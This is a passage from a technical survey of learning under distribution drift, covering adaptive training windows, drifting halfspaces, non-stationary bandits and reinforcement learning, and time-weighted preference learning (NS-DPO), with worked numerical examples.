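The formulas for the best window depend on δ, which a learner rarely knows. Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that doesn't need δ, provided that at each step some hypothesis is exactly right. In a good window, the current target contradicts only about $d$ of the labels, up to a logarithmic factor. Their learner therefore extends its window backward as long as some hypothesis makes no more than about that many mistakes on every stretch of the window ending at the latest example. Up to logarithmic factors, its error matches the known guarantee for a learner told the drift at every step in advance. This holds even if the drift rate varies and includes occasional large jumps.

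With a constant drift rate, the number of mistakes still grows in proportion to time. Hanneke and colleagues show that an algorithm can keep the number of mistakes over $T$ steps growing more slowly than $T$ whenever the total drift does too. They prove that this condition is also necessary for straight boundaries through the centre of a circle, with inputs spread evenly around it. In the proof, a coin flip at each step determines whether the boundary rotates or stays put. The learner can only guess the labels of inputs between the two possible boundaries, so its expected mistakes grow at least in proportion to the total drift.

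When labels are noisy, the learner can no longer detect drift by counting mistakes, because even the best hypothesis makes many. Hanneke and Yang posed this case as an open problem in 2019, and Mazzetto and Upfal solved it by comparing windows of growing length. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it computes the discrepancy between the latest $m$ examples and the latest $2m$, which is the largest difference in any hypothesis's average loss between the two sets. If the discrepancy is at most $4S(m)$, where $S(m)$ is a bound on the sampling error that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and trains on the latest $m$ examples.

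The algorithm never estimates the drift itself. When the gap is small, doubling the window reduces the sampling error by enough to offset any drift that the test may have missed. A large gap cannot come from sampling noise alone, so some distribution in the last $2m$ steps must differ from the current one by more than $S(m)$, and a longer window could have a drift error at least that large.

The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off between sampling error and drift, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length. The constant can matter in practice. For example, if $d = 1$, $S(m) = 1/\sqrt{m}$, and one hypothesis's loss rises steadily by $\delta = 10^{-6}$ per step, then the gap between the two windows, ignoring noise, is $m\delta/2$, which first exceeds the threshold at $m = 65{,}536$. That window is about ten times as long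 as the best one, and the error formula gives 0.07 for it, compared with 0.019 for the best window. The real $S(m)$ would usually be larger, because it must also cover unlucky samples, and this would make the window even longer.

The algorithm must also find the largest gap. With two possible labels, it can flip the labels in the newer half of the $2m$ examples and look for the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the altered data. That hypothesis does well on the older half and badly on the newer half. This search is too slow for many hypothesis classes, but Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation within a factor of α worsens the guarantee by a factor of at most order α².

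The adaptive window can also do much better than a fixed one based on the true drift rate. In Mazzetto and Upfal's example, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the hypotheses are thresholds in both directions, so $d = 2$. Two intervals, each of length δ/2, alternate in having labels opposite to their current ones. The labels change on a fraction δ of inputs at almost every step, so a method given only δ keeps about $\delta^{-2/3}$ examples and guarantees an error of order $\delta^{1/3}$. But no past distribution differs from the current one by more than δ, so the adaptive algorithm can keep almost its whole history, for an error of about $\delta + \sqrt{2/T}$ after $T$ steps.

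With a drift rate of one in a million, the fixed window's guarantee stays at about 0.01 however long the learner runs. The adaptive guarantee falls to about 0.0014 after a million steps, ignoring constants and the small logarithmic term. The example resembles the film rewards in the first section, which never moved far even though their variation budget kept growing.

Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound in terms of the relevant distance. Let $D_m$ be a limit on how far the current distribution may be from any of those in the last $m$ steps. If the minimum of $\sqrt{d/m} + D_m$ over $m$ is below 1/3, then for any algorithm, some sequence of distributions within these limits leads to an error of that order with probability at least 1/8. Their upper bound therefore matches the lower bound up to constants and the small logarithmic term.

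### The cost of fast computation

Finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes can take exponential time. This is a problem even when each step has a correct hypothesis, because that hypothesis may differ from step to step, and drift can leave no single hypothesis that fits all the labels in a window. Much of the work on faster methods concerns halfspaces, which classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on.

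In *Regret Minimization with Concept Drift*, Crammer, Mansour and colleagues (2010) let an adversary choose both the distribution of inputs and their labels. They compare the learner with the best sequence of hypotheses that changes slowly except for at most $K$ large shifts. This benchmark lies between those of static and dynamic regret. Their general method is inefficient, but they also give an efficient one for halfspaces. Hanneke and colleagues calculate that the halfspace method has an error rate of about $(d\delta)^{1/4}$ when the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, the boundary passes through the centre and the labels are noise-free.

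In the same setting, Hanneke and colleagues reduce the error rate to about $\sqrt{d\delta}$ with an efficient algorithm. With 100 dimensions and a drift rate of one in a million, this lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm first finds a rough boundary, then refines it using only the labels of inputs near that boundary, which are the informative ones. It therefore needs only a fraction of the labels, of order $\sqrt{d\delta}$ times a logarithmic factor. That factor is about 28 in this example, so the learner would still request roughly a quarter of the labels.

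In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of uniform inputs and allow noisy labels. Under Massart noise, each input's label flips with its own unknown probability of at most η, where η < 1/2. The noise can change from step to step, but a halfspace must always determine the labels before noise is added, and the total variation distance between the distributions at consecutive steps must be at most δ.

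They first show that the cube-root rate is avoidable under this kind of noise. With unlimited running time, an algorithm can achieve an error of about $\sqrt{d\delta/(1-2\eta)}$ for any class of VC dimension $d$, up to logarithmic factors. This is possible because wherever a hypothesis disagrees with the true rule, the label is clearly more likely to match the true rule. Without such an assumption, two hypotheses can disagree on many inputs and each be right on nearly half of them, which makes them hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for halfspaces, up to logarithmic factors, even when every label has the same chance of flipping. At η = 0.4, the noise increases the error by a factor of only about 2.2.

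The efficient algorithm of Ma and colleagues assumes that inputs have length 1 and that none lies within a distance γ, the margin, of the true boundary. It works in epochs of about $\delta^{-2/3}$ steps. In the first half of an epoch it adjusts its boundary slightly after each example, and in the second half it tests all the boundaries this produced and keeps the best for the next epoch. The algorithm must be given δ, γ and η in advance. The true boundary can rotate a long way while the distribution barely changes if few inputs lie between the old and new positions, so the proof bounds the change in predictions instead of the movement of the boundary.

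At any sufficiently late step, the algorithm's total error rate is at most about $\eta + \delta^{1/3}/\gamma$ with probability at least 0.9. This bound can be well above the best halfspace's error rate. For example, if η is 0.3 but most labels flip only 10% of the time, the best halfspace is wrong on little more than 10% of inputs, while the bound is at least 30%. Even without drift, achieving an error rate below η is computationally hard. When all labels have the same chance of flipping, a variant of the algorithm has an error rate within about $\delta^{1/3}/\gamma$ of the best halfspace's. Without noise, another variant has an error rate of about $\sqrt{\delta}/\gamma^{3/2}$, compared with $\sqrt{\delta}/\gamma^2$ for Helmbold and Long's method.

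When labels are noisy, the error of fast algorithms may have to scale with the cube root of the drift rate δ rather than the square root. In Ma and colleagues' hard case, the true label is always positive until roughly the last $\delta^{-2/3}$ steps, when a growing share of inputs turns negative along one of many possible directions. They prove that no test based on a low-degree polynomial of the data can reliably detect the change. If such tests are as powerful as any fast algorithm for problems of this type, as is commonly conjectured, no efficient learner can guarantee an error below about $\delta^{1/3}/\gamma^{1/6}$, where γ is the margin. At a drift rate of one in a million, the cube root is 0.01 and the square root is 0.001, so using a fast algorithm would multiply the error by ten. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on δ but not on γ. With a margin of 0.01, the upper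 bound's factor of 1/γ is 100, while the lower bound's factor of $1/\gamma^{1/6}$ is about 2.2.

### When the learner's own actions move the data

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) considers a learner whose actions can change the data it will see next, as when recommendations alter users' tastes. It studies how well the loss measured so far predicts the loss one step ahead. For this purpose, Zaichyk defines a drift budget, $C_T$, which adds up, over $T$ steps, how far the data distribution would have moved anyway and, multiplied by a fixed weight, how far the learner's actions move it. Zaichyk measures both in Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart from samples.

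The drift-feedback bound compares the average loss on the observed stream with the average loss that the same predictors would have had one step later. Ignoring constants, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C_T}{T},$$

plus a term that is negligible when the learner's actions are small. If the average drift $C_T/T$ stays at 0.001, the first term matches it after a million steps, and further data can reduce the bound by at most half.

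The bound requires the distributions to belong to a smooth family and stay within a limited region of it. They must also change smoothly with the learner's actions, and when a distribution moves, a predictor's expected loss may change at most in proportion to the distance. Random variation in the losses must not have heavy tails. The learner must choose its predictor and action before it sees the current example.

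An inaccurate learner can still have a small gap between its past loss and its next loss. A forecaster that flips a coin for every yes-or-no question is wrong half the time before and after any drift, so its past loss predicts its next loss well. Zaichyk gives another example where the correct answer alternates between $A$ and $-A$. A learner that repeats the last answer has a squared loss of $4A^2$ at every step, while one that always predicts zero has a loss of only $A^2$. The first learner's losses alone do not show whether the problem is hard or the learner's method is bad.

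Zaichyk also states a matching lower bound for a subclass of problems in which the learner's actions push the distribution back and forth. Under this bound, no estimate of the average next-step loss can have a worst-case error of lower order than $C_T/T$. This seems wrong when drift is fast, because an evaluator can wait one step and score each predictor on the next example. These delayed scores equal the next-step loss on average, and their mean has a random error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ however fast the data moves. Only the final predictor has no later example to test it on, which adds an error of at most order $1/T$ when losses are bounded.

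The upper bound is unaffected, but drift can bias the usual average of same-step losses. Suppose a learner updates its predictor at every step, and each time the data then move in a way that raises the new predictor's expected loss by 0.01. The measured average will stay about 0.01 too low however long the record grows. Scoring each predictor one step later removes the bias.

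## What regret is unavoidable when only the chosen action's reward is seen?

The learners in the previous section could check every hypothesis against every example. A learner with bandit feedback must try another action to find out whether it has improved, and loses reward if that action is still worse.

Besbes and colleagues study this problem with $K$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a variation budget of $V_T$ over $T$ rounds. They show that the lowest dynamic regret an algorithm can guarantee is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of $K$.

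### Restarting at fixed intervals

Their algorithm divides the run into blocks of $b$ rounds and restarts learning in each one. Within a block it uses Exp3, an older bandit algorithm that gives each action a weight. In most rounds Exp3 chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight, and in a small share of rounds it picks one uniformly at random. It estimates the chosen action's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, then raises the action's weight according to the estimate. The division scales up rewards more for rarely chosen actions, which makes the estimate correct on average for every action.

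Over $b$ rounds, the static regret of Exp3 is at most of order $\sqrt{Kb}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound holds for any sequence of rewards, so it applies even when they drift within a block. Summing over the $T/b$ blocks gives a bound of order $T\sqrt{K/b}$, up to the same factor.

That total compares the learner with the best fixed action in each block, so it leaves out the loss from keeping to one action while the rewards move. Suppose the rewards change by $v$ in total during a block. The best fixed action can then never be more than $2v$ worse than another action, because that other action would have been better throughout the block. Keeping to one action costs at most $2bv$ in the block, and at most $2bV_T$ in the whole run. Therefore

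$$\text{regret} \lesssim T\sqrt{\frac{K}{b}} + 2bV_T.$$

The two terms balance when $b$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and both are then of order $K^{1/3}V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

For example, let $T$ = 100,000, $K$ = 2 and $V_T$ = 1. The recommended block has about 2,400 rounds, so the algorithm restarts about 40 times, and in each block it chooses uniformly at random in about 44 rounds. With all the constants from the proof, learning adds at most about 6,450 to the regret and drift adds at most about 4,800. The total is at most about 11,250, or 0.11 per round. (The theorem's final formula gives 28,500 because the last step of the proof rounds up loosely.) A stale policy's regret could be almost 100,000, since a budget of 1 lets two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 swap rewards at the start.

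If every reward can move by δ in each round, then $V_T = \delta T$ and the regret is of order $(K\delta)^{1/3}T$. The average regret per round stays at about $(K\delta)^{1/3}$ however long the learner runs, which is the same cube root that limited the learners with noisy labels. In an earlier paper, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), Besbes, Gur and Zeevi prove that when the budget $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret of every algorithm.

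Besbes and colleagues also simulated two actions whose rewards follow sine waves. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted two-thirds power. With a budget proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, it grew as $T^{0.92}$, although the theory limits the long-run exponent to 0.83. The simulations ran for up to 40,000 rounds, which was probably too short to show the long-run rate.

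### Why no algorithm can do much better

The lower bound comes from changes slightly too small to notice in time. In each block, one action has mean reward $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the others have $1/2$. The better action is chosen at random, independently in each block, so what the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next.

Finding the good action among $K$ takes about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/b}$, this is roughly the whole block of $b$ rounds, so the learner loses on the order of $\varepsilon$ in most rounds. Each change of the good action uses $\varepsilon$ of the budget $V_T$, so there can be at most $V_T/\varepsilon$ changes. The shortest blocks that stay within the budget have about $K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ rounds, and losing about $\varepsilon$ per round over $T$ rounds then gives a total regret of about $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

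With the numbers from the example, each block has about 2,700 rounds and ε is about 0.027. If a learner splits a block evenly between the two actions, its estimate of the difference in their rewards still has a standard error of 0.019 at the end of the block, when it is too late to use the estimate. The true difference is only 1.4 times the standard error.

The constant of 1/8 printed in the proof doesn't follow from the line before it, but the argument works with shorter blocks. With blocks of about 930 rounds and ε of about 0.009, the same steps show that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 280 in the example. The best possible guarantee therefore lies between about 280 and 11,250. The theory gives the growth of regret with $T$, $K$ and $V_T$ much more precisely than its size.

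### How much of the regret comes from limited feedback?

The hard case would remain hard even if the learner saw both actions' rewards, because the noise would still prevent it from detecting a difference of ε until late in the block. With full information and noisy rewards, the factor $K^{1/3}$ in the regret shrinks to $(\log K)^{1/3}$, but the power of $T$ stays the same.

Limited feedback adds regret even without noise. Suppose a good action earns 0.5, a bad one earns 0, and the bad one may at some point jump to 1. The learner must keep checking the bad action. Checking every $m$ rounds adds $T/(2m)$ regret, and the learner may miss the jump for up to $m$ rounds, so the best it can do is regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Zhang's restart bound for low-variance rewards includes this regret as a separate monitoring term of order $\sqrt{KV_TT}$.

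The table gives the resulting rates for the example with $T$ = 100,000, $K$ = 2 and $V_T$ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms of $T$.

| What the learner sees | Noisy rewards | Exact rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen action's reward | $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3} \approx$ 2,700 | $\sqrt{KV_TT} \approx$ 450 |
| Every action's reward | $(V_T\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3} \approx$ 1,900 | $2V_T$ = 2 |

In the last case, the learner picks the action that was best in the previous round and loses at most twice the latest change. With two actions, noise accounts for most of the regret. With 1,000 actions, the two rates for noisy rewards would differ by a factor of about five.

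Much of the theory of full information measures drift by the movement of the best decision instead of the rewards. In online convex optimization, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set, such as a way to divide a sum of money among investments, and then sees the whole loss function for that round. Let $u_t$ be the best point in round $t$, and let $P_T$ be the total distance that $u_t$ moves during the run. The learner takes a step of size η against the slope of the latest loss. If the set has diameter 1 and no slope exceeds 1, then

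$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1 + 2P_T}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The first term is the regret from lagging behind a moving target, and the second is the regret from overreacting to single rounds. The best step size gives $\sqrt{T(1+2P_T)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. No algorithm can improve on this order. If the target jumps unpredictably at the start of each of $P_T$ equal blocks, any algorithm incurs regret of about $\sqrt{T/P_T}$ per block, for a total of $\sqrt{TP_T}$.

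With two actions, the decision is the probability of choosing the first one, so the best decision moves by 1 whenever the two rewards cross. A slow drift with one crossing therefore has $P_T$ = 1, and for $T$ = 100,000 the bound is about 550. In the hard case above, the best action changes in about half of the 36 moves between blocks, so the bound is about 1,900, in line with the table. The two measures therefore give similar bounds in the worst case, but $P_T$ gives a much lower bound when the rewards move a lot and rarely cross. It can give a higher bound if the rewards keep crossing by tiny amounts.

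### Restarts, sliding windows and discounting

Many bandit algorithms choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound instead of randomizing as Exp3 does. This bound is the estimated reward plus a bonus that is larger for actions with less data. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that such an algorithm reaches the best possible order of regret if it restarts periodically, keeps a sliding window of recent rewards, or discounts old rewards. They also give versions for rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are common.

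Since the order is the same, the choice depends on practical differences. A restart discards all data, so the learner must try every action again, while at the end of a block it uses data up to $b$ rounds old. A sliding window avoids these swings, but the learner must store every reward in the window so that it can remove each one later. With discounting, a reward from $k$ rounds ago has weight $\gamma^k$, and the learner stores only a weighted sum and a weighted count for each action. Setting $\gamma$ to about 0.9996 gives an effective memory of about 2,400 rounds.

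With a window or discounting, the learner returns to neglected actions without a separate schedule, because an action's bonus grows as its old data expires or loses weight. Restarts are cruder but work with any learning algorithm, so most general-purpose methods use them.

### When nobody knows the budget

All three methods need a block length, window or discount that depends on $V_T$. Cheung and colleagues propose choosing the window with a second bandit algorithm, which they call "bandit over bandit". The run is divided into blocks of $H$ rounds. The second algorithm picks one of $J$ window lengths at the start of each block and uses the total reward in the block to evaluate that choice.

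The outer algorithm makes $T/H$ choices, each worth up to $H$, so its regret is of order $H\sqrt{JT/H} = \sqrt{JHT}$. Short blocks keep this small, but no window can be longer than its block. If $H = \sqrt{T}$, the outer algorithm's regret and the regret from too short a window are both about $T^{3/4}$. For $T$ = 100,000, blocks have 316 rounds, far fewer than the ideal window of 2,400, and regret is about $T^{3/4}$, or 5,600, instead of 2,700. This extra regret stops mattering once $V_T$ exceeds about $T^{1/4}$, which is 18 here, because the ideal window is then short as well.

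The problem is much easier with full information, because the learner can score every candidate window or step size in every round, as in Khodadadian's method. A bandit learner finds out what a candidate earns only by following it.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, claim that their method, MASTER, achieves the best known rates without being given the budget. MASTER takes a learning algorithm designed for fixed rewards and runs several copies of it. One copy lasts for a whole block, and shorter copies start at random times and take over until they finish. MASTER restarts everything if a short copy earns much more than an earlier optimistic estimate of the achievable reward, which suggests that some action has improved. It also restarts if the rewards have fallen well short of the optimistic estimates, which suggests that something has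 got worse.

Wei and Luo state a regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{LT},\, V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$ for most of the problems they consider, where $L$ is the number of changes. Under slow drift, $L$ is close to $T$, so only the second term is useful.

In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculate that the thresholds of MASTER's two tests are too high for either to trigger a restart unless the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds. For two actions, with the settings that Wei and Luo suggest, the minimum is 143 billion. Up to a horizon of about $4 \times 10^{14}$, the regret bound is also larger than $T$, the most regret any learner can have when rewards are between 0 and 1. For $T$ = 100,000, the calculated bound is about 270 million.

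The claimed rate may not hold. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the proof. MASTER decides at random when to start each copy, and a key lemma conditions on an event that changes the probability of these starts but still uses the original probability. Gerogiannis et al. believe the error cannot be repaired and invalidates the regret bound. They have also proposed a rival method, so an independent check would be valuable.

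### Changes that matter

Suk and Kpotufe (2022) handle the unknown budget differently, for bandits with a finite number $K$ of actions. Their algorithm ignores changes that would not hurt a learner much. An action suffers "significant regret" if, over some stretch of $n$ rounds, it falls short of the best available rewards by a total of more than about $\sqrt{Kn}$. This is roughly what a learner would lose anyway while finding the best action in a fixed problem. A "significant shift" occurs when every action has suffered significant regret since the last such shift. Until then, at least one action stays safe to use.

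Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and in each round the first falls by 0.00001 and the second rises by 0.00001, until they reach 0 and 1. They cross at round 10,000. The second action suffers significant regret early on, when it is clearly worse. The first action doesn't suffer significant regret until about 2,700 rounds after the crossing, when its total regret reaches about 74. This is the only significant shift in 100,000 rounds, because the second action remains the best.

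Suk and Kpotufe prove that an algorithm that doesn't know when the significant shifts occur can match, up to logarithmic factors, one that restarts at exactly those shifts. If the phases between shifts have lengths $n_1, n_2, \dots$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{Kn_1} + \sqrt{Kn_2} + \dots$, or about 580 in the example. The variation-budget formula gives about 2,300, and $\sqrt{LT}$ gives about 77,000 because the rewards change 60,000 times.

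The result also implies the usual worst-case rate. The action that is best at the end of a phase with $n$ rounds suffered significant regret earlier in the phase, so at some point it was worse than another action by at least $\sqrt{K/n}$. For it to become the best, some reward must have moved by at least half that amount. Shorter phases therefore require more variation. Summing the regret over phases under a variation budget of $V_T$ again gives a bound of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, but without requiring knowledge of $V_T$.

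### Does smooth drift permit a better rate?

The rewards in the lower bound jump at the start of each block. A user's tastes may change more smoothly, so that even the speed of the change varies slowly. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) shows that regret can then grow as $T^{3/5}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, with a nearly matching lower bound. These results assume that the total movement stays bounded as $T$ grows, so a longer run means slower drift.

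A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose an action's reward has a small bump that lasts for a fraction $h$ of the run. If the reward's speed has a limit, the bump's height can be about $h$. If the speed must also change gradually, a bump that rises and falls within the same time can have a height of only about $h^2$. In general, write $h^\beta$, where β measures smoothness. The learner cannot detect the bump in time if $h^\beta\sqrt{hT}$ is at most about 1, because the noise in an average over $hT$ rounds is about $1/\sqrt{hT}$. The widest undetectable bump therefore has $h = T^{-1/(2\beta+1)}$. If such bumps fill the run, the learner loses

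$$T \cdot h^\beta = T^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}.$$

*Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* gives this lower bound for every whole number β. For $T$ = 100,000 and β = 1, the bumps last about 2,150 rounds and are 0.02 high, and the regret is about 2,150. For β = 2, they last 10,000 rounds but are only 0.01 high, and the regret is about 1,000. As β increases, the rate approaches the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for fixed rewards, which is about 320 here.

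*Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* establishes the best possible rate for every smoothness level β, including non-integer levels, and gives an algorithm that attains it without knowing β or the speed of the drift. An algorithm that needed β to achieve this rate would be of little use, since nobody measures how smoothly a user's tastes change. Smoothness lowers the regret by ruling out the fast, small reversals that make the worst case hard. It doesn't remove the $\sqrt{T}$ regret of finding the best action from scratch.

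### Detecting changes or fading out old data

Discounting old data loses information even when rewards are not changing. A learner could instead keep all its data until a test detects a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches under drift. Its method, DAL, combines a bandit algorithm for fixed rewards, a statistical test for changes in average reward, and a schedule that tries a chosen set of actions at regular intervals. When the test detects a change, DAL restarts the learner. WeightUCB gives old data less weight, and in this experiment it was given the true amount of variation in advance.

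A hidden vector, representing for example a user's tastes, determined the rewards, and it moved each round by a random step of length at most δ. In the linear version, the mean reward measured how well the action's features matched the vector. The other two versions passed this match through an S-shaped curve, after which one added Gaussian noise and the other gave a reward of 0 or 1.

DAL had lower regret than WeightUCB when drift was slow. At the smallest values of δ, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in the version with an S-shaped curve and Gaussian noise, and 3.4 times DAL's in the version with rewards of 0 or 1. WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL once δ exceeded about 0.1 in the linear version and about 1 in the version with rewards of 0 or 1. In the version with an S-shaped curve and Gaussian noise, DAL's regret was always lower, but WeightUCB's came within 3–4% of it as δ approached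 1.

Drift is very fast at these crossover points. In the linear version, the hidden vector has length at most 1, and a random walk with δ = 0.1 covers that distance in about 140 rounds. With rewards of 0 or 1, the vector has length at most 3 and could cover that distance in about 11 rounds at δ = 1. For any drift a person would call gradual, detection did better in the experiment. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that a slowly drifting problem looks like a fixed one over the learner's recent data, so the fixed-reward algorithm works well until the accumulated change is large enough to detect.

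No theorem supports this yet. DAL's regret bound covers only sudden changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. The steps in the experiment were also random. Steady drift would add up to a large change sooner, so both the harm and the detection would come earlier. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested steady drift over 50,000 rounds and again found that DAL performed well, but all of these results come from the group that designed DAL.

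The schedule for trying actions can cause long delays in detecting changes. In a separate test with about nine sudden changes in 50,000 rounds, DAL tried the monitored actions in a fixed rotation and used only those trials for detection. It detected about five of the nine changes, after an average of 1,624 rounds. When it concentrated the trials on actions that already showed signs of change, it detected about six, and the average delay fell to 1,030 rounds, but regret hardly changed. Over a million rounds, the same approach reduced the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and regret by 13%.

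### When actions have lasting consequences

In an MDP, the learner has to find out which states its actions lead to, as well as which rewards they bring. Suppose it goes through $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and earns at most 1 per step. In a fixed MDP, the best algorithms have a regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3T}$. Now let $v$ be the most by which any policy's expected total reward per episode changes over the whole run, adding up all the movements. Restarting every $b$ episodes then costs roughly

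$$T\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3}{b}} + 2bv,$$

which is of order $H(SAv)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the best $b$. With one state and one step per episode, this is the bandit rate. (The calculation is a guide and not a proof, because algorithms for fixed MDPs may not tolerate drift within a block.)

The value of $v$ depends on what drifts. Let $V$ be the sum, over all steps and episodes, of the largest change in any reward or in any state's transition probabilities. If only the rewards drift, $v$ is at most $V$. If transitions also drift, $v$ can be as large as about $HV$, because a change in transitions affects every later step, and the rate becomes $H^{4/3}(SAV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Mao and colleagues (2021) prove a lower bound of this order for MDPs where both can drift. The upper bound for their restarting algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, has $H^{5/3}$ in place of $H^{4/3}$.

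By this estimate, regret is lower by a factor of $H^{1/3}$ in an MDP where only the rewards drift, or about 4.6 for episodes of 100 steps. The learner can also keep what it has learned about the transitions and discard only its old rewards, an advantage that the restart calculation leaves out. But it has to know that the transitions are fixed. If a film service assumes they are and then redesigns its app, it will plan with outdated transition probabilities.

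Frequent restarts are unattractive because the learner has so much to relearn after each one. With 10 states, 2 actions, 100,000 episodes of 10 steps each and $v$ = 1, the best block length is about 58,000 episodes, so the learner would restart only once. The two-action bandit with the same budget restarted about 40 times. Ignoring constants, the learner's regret would be about 58,000 out of a possible million.

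For sudden changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove in *DARLING* that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}$, where $N_T$ is the number of changes, because each change can give the learner a new problem to solve from scratch. Their algorithm, also called DARLING, matches this bound without knowing $N_T$. It acts at random in some episodes, which it uses only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed.

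The guarantee requires that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability at every step. Some simple problems fall far short of this requirement. If only one exact sequence of 30 choices between two actions leads to a certain state, random actions reach it about once in a billion episodes. DARLING's test environments include problems of this kind, and almost all of the experiments violated the theorem's conditions. DARLING still earned more reward than its rivals on all ten benchmarks with sudden changes, and it also did well under drift. In the five benchmarks with small sets of states, it beat RestartQ-UCB under drift even though RestartQ-UCB had prior information about the changes. MASTER's tests could not have helped it in these experiments, since they would have needed at least $10^{19}$ episodes to trigger a restart.

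Large problems need some structure that lets the learner generalize between states. In a linear MDP, rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, and the lower bound for sudden changes becomes $d\sqrt{H^3N_TT}$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. In a low-rank MDP, the learner must also discover the features. Cheng, Yang and Liang (2023) give an algorithm for drifting low-rank MDPs that doesn't need to know the amount of drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that its analysis assumes a minimum probability, $p_m$, of moving from any state to any other in one step, and that its bounds grow with $1/p_m$. With $S$ states, $p_m$ is at most $1/S$, so the bounds grow with the number of states, which the low-rank structure was meant to prevent. The assumption can't hold at all when there are infinitely many states.

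Drift also affects computing time, which regret bounds don't measure. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Peng and Papadimitriou (2023) study how long it takes to update the values of an MDP when a single reward or transition probability changes. In the worst case, each update takes time almost proportional to the number of states, unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability problems is false. Updates can take this long because a change in one state can affect the values of all the states that lead to it. Updating the values after adding a new action is much faster.

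A second argument for restarts is that their worst-case regret is often no higher than that of continuous updating, as Gerogiannis and colleagues note in their analysis of MASTER. But the worst case requires a change that affects almost every value. When a single film becomes slightly less popular, most values in a recommendation system will hardly change, and a few local updates may be enough.

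## What if the objective is known only through changing human judgements?

The learners in the previous sections observed rewards or correct answers. Often nobody can express the objective as a number, and the learner has only people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. If those judgements change, the people may have changed their minds, made mistakes or responded to the learner.

### Inferring a reward from comparisons

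The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each option a reward and assumes that a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The learner infers rewards by working backwards from choices. If a user prefers comedies to documentaries in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated lead is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. With many options, the learner looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

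Pooling comparisons from different times fails when preferences have changed in between. Suppose a film service collects one comparison a day from a user for 100 days. Comedies lead documentaries by 1 in reward for the first 70 days, and documentaries lead by 1 for the last 30. Over the whole period, comedies win about 59% of the comparisons, so the service estimates that they lead by 0.37. It will recommend comedies to a user who now prefers documentaries 73% of the time. Collecting more comparisons each day would only make the service more confident in the wrong answer. The service also can't detect the change from the pooled total, because a user with constant, nearly indifferent tastes would produce the same total.

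### Giving old comparisons less weight

Developers train language models using comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to a prompt. One method fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty of weight τ for moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. If π is the best policy for this penalized objective, the reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$ equals $\tau\log[\pi(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can use the language model's own probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula.

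Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to drift and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They let the reward depend on time, so a person at step $t$ prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a,t) - r(x,b,t))$. The aim is to learn the reward at the current step, $T$. If comparison $i$ took place at step $t_i$ and the person preferred $a_i$ to $b_i$, the loss is

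$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(b_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_i|x_i)}\right).$$

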